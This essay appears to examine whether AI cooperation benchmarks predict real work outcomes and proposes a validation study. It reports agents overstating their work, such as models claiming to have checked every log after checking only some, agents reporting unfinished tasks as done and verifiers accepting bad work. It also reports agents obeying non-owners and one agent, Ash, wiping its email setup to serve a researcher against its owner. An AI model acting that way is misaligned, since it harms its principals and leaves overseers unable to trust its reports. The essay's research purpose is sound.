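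Experiments with bigger teams suggest that cooperation scores sometimes don't predict results in real work. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra all scored 100% on reporting a teammate's misconduct. In a further task, each model had to review its teammates' work after one teammate had deleted entries from a log. In 74% of runs with sixteen teammates, the two Claude models checked only some of the logs, missed the deletion and still made a claim about every log. They never did this with four or fewer teammates. GPT-6 Astra opened all sixteen logs every time. This difference, which didn't show up in the misconduct scores, would matter a great deal to a firm relying on one agent to check the others.

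A different problem with the negotiation tasks is that a model can score low and still reach a valuable deal. The tasks reward a model for holding firm against a pushy teammate until the pair reaches the best joint deal. The leading models fully succeeded in only 14% of tests, but their agreements were worth 95% of the best possible total. Across all the models in their default settings, agreements were worth about 93% of that total when the model gave in and 92% when it held firm without fully succeeding. Wu and colleagues therefore report the value of the deals alongside the score.

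### What could count as a real outcome

A validation study needs an outcome that matters outside the test. Merged code is probably the easiest outcome to collect, because a repository records every change and who accepted it. But agents can get more changes merged by keeping to their own files, as some of Anthropic's did, and a maintainer may later undo a bad change. A better measure would be the share of changes still in place after a month, taking into account the repairs other people had to make.

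Someone other than the agents should decide whether the work is done. In *TeamBench*, the agents assigned to verify a team's work often failed at it, in some cases by accepting bad work.

Users' losses are closer to what principals care about, and the size of those losses matters. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticises benchmarks that record only whether an answer is right or wrong. Suppose one group of agents fails on 5 jobs in 100 and loses $20 each time, while another fails on only 1 in 100 but loses $5,000. The second group has a better pass rate but loses 50 times as much money. Outsiders' losses should count too, as in the bottled-water example.

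Incident reports record real harm, but they rarely say how often agents did similar work without incident. Ten incidents in 100,000 jobs is a much better record than three in 1,000. Higher cooperation scores can also go with more harm, because cooperation was part of the harm in the attack on Hugging Face that Wijk and colleagues investigated. According to METR's recommendations, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, outsiders would need to rerun the models involved, read full transcripts and interview staff to learn why such an incident happened. A validation study would need similar access to the jobs without incidents.

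Researchers can also observe agents in a working environment without scripting what happens. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers in February 2026. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents, tried to make them fail, and found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, passed unsafe practices to one another and sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

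In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret from Ash's owner, and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message. After the researcher pressed it and twice confirmed the request, Ash reset its whole email setup and lost access to its mail. A benchmark that counted how often an agent helps when asked could have scored this as a success, even though Ash helped the researcher against its owner's interests.

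This kind of observation finds failures that a test designer wouldn't have thought to include, but it can't validate a score. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that the failures exist, not to estimate how often they happen. The study covered only two models, and any score that differs between two models correlates perfectly with any outcome that differs between them. The four Kimi K2.5 agents also used a different server from the two Claude Opus 4.6 agents, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the model from that of its surroundings. The researchers deliberately left out security precautions recommended for the agents' software. A longer study with more models, the same conditions for each, and a count of ordinary requests could measure how often the failures happen.

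### How the candidate metrics compare

Across the eight models in Yadav and colleagues' information exchange, the number of tasks a group finished had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of requests its agents answered and 0.86 with the share of ready tasks they handed in. These correlations don't show that either measure can predict results, because both measures come from the same runs as the output, and handing in tasks is part of producing it. But this rough comparison suggests that for these models ordinary competence mattered at least as much as helpfulness.

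| Metric | Evidence that it predicts results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | No direct test. The closest measure in Kumar and colleagues, public goods contributions, went with less accurate and less complete reports | Changes greatly with the wording of the prompt |
| Group welfare | No test of whether welfare in a game predicts welfare at work | Leaves out people outside the group |
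| Effort | Slightly more accurate reports, but lower quality and completeness | May reflect a habit of choosing high numbers |
| Restraint in using shared resources (O-Ring) | Better reports on all three grades | May measure thrift or competence |
| Response to sanctions | Large estimates that point in opposite directions | Hard to separate from how much a model takes anyway |
| Response rate | Correlation of 0.57 with group output in eight models, within one exercise | Rewards favours that an agent should refuse |

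The O-Ring score has the best predictive record, but its connection with cooperation is the least clear. A developer who has to choose today would do better to measure group welfare on tasks that closely resemble the intended job, and to record losses to outsiders separately. That test assumes that the tasks are similar to the job, which is a weaker assumption than that a game reveals a general disposition. The cooperation rate has the least support as a forecast, although it is the easiest to compute.

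### A study that could settle it

The number of models sets a limit on what a study can detect. With *n* models, a correlation reaches the usual 5% significance level only if it exceeds

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{n-2+t^2}},$$

where *t* is the standard cutoff for *n* − 2 degrees of freedom. The bar of about 0.71 for eight models drops to 0.46 with the 19 that Wu and colleagues tested and 0.31 with 41. A study that only just clears the bar is still a gamble, because if the true correlation is 0.31, a study of 41 models will miss it about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, researchers need about 29 models, and for 0.3 they need about 85.

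There may not be 85 models that anyone would consider deploying. Several firms would have to pool their records, or researchers would have to settle for detecting only strong relationships. Testing models in mixed teams would give researchers more information about each one. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so researchers could compare each model's results across eleven partners and separate its contribution from theirs. The analysis would still have to treat the sample as 12 models, not 66 independent pairs, because the pairs share members.

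Before seeing any results, the researchers should publish each model's score, the outcome they expect and the result that would prove them wrong. Patel and colleagues have drafted conditions of this kind for agent benchmarks. For instance, they say their concern about unstable rankings would be moot if the old and new rankings correlated at 0.85 or more in most of their tests. They have promised to publish a refutation if their conditions fail, but have not yet run the study.

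Firms would then randomly assign the teams similar, ordinary jobs, such as fixing bugs in a shared program, with people able to stop the teams. If firms instead gave the hardest work to the models they trusted most, a good model could end up with the worst record. People who didn't know which models were in a team would judge its work, and the records would include every job, not just the failures.

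A cooperation score would also have to improve on the predictions the firm can already make. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) shows how to test this, although the outcome it predicted was not cooperation. It compares predictions for models left out of the analysis, with and without an extra set of test questions. Adding the questions to an ordinary benchmark score raised the share of variation explained only from 15.2% to 15.4%. With just six models, this result doesn't show whether the questions add a useful gain.

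Instead of using games, a firm could test models on a short trial of the job itself. Kumar and colleagues estimate that 20 rounds of all six games, enough for a reliable profile, take about as long as three of their science projects. A firm with a job of that size could run it three times in the same period. A proxy that uses little compute would be far more useful for something like MAMUBench, where a full set of runs uses billions of tokens.

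Models may also be retired before the records are complete. Two of the seven models in the benchmark that Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited have been retired. The study should therefore run continuously, adding each new model with its prediction already on file. If scores kept predicting results from one generation of models to the next, developers would have a reason to trust the score of a model that nobody had yet deployed, even if every model in the first group had been withdrawn.
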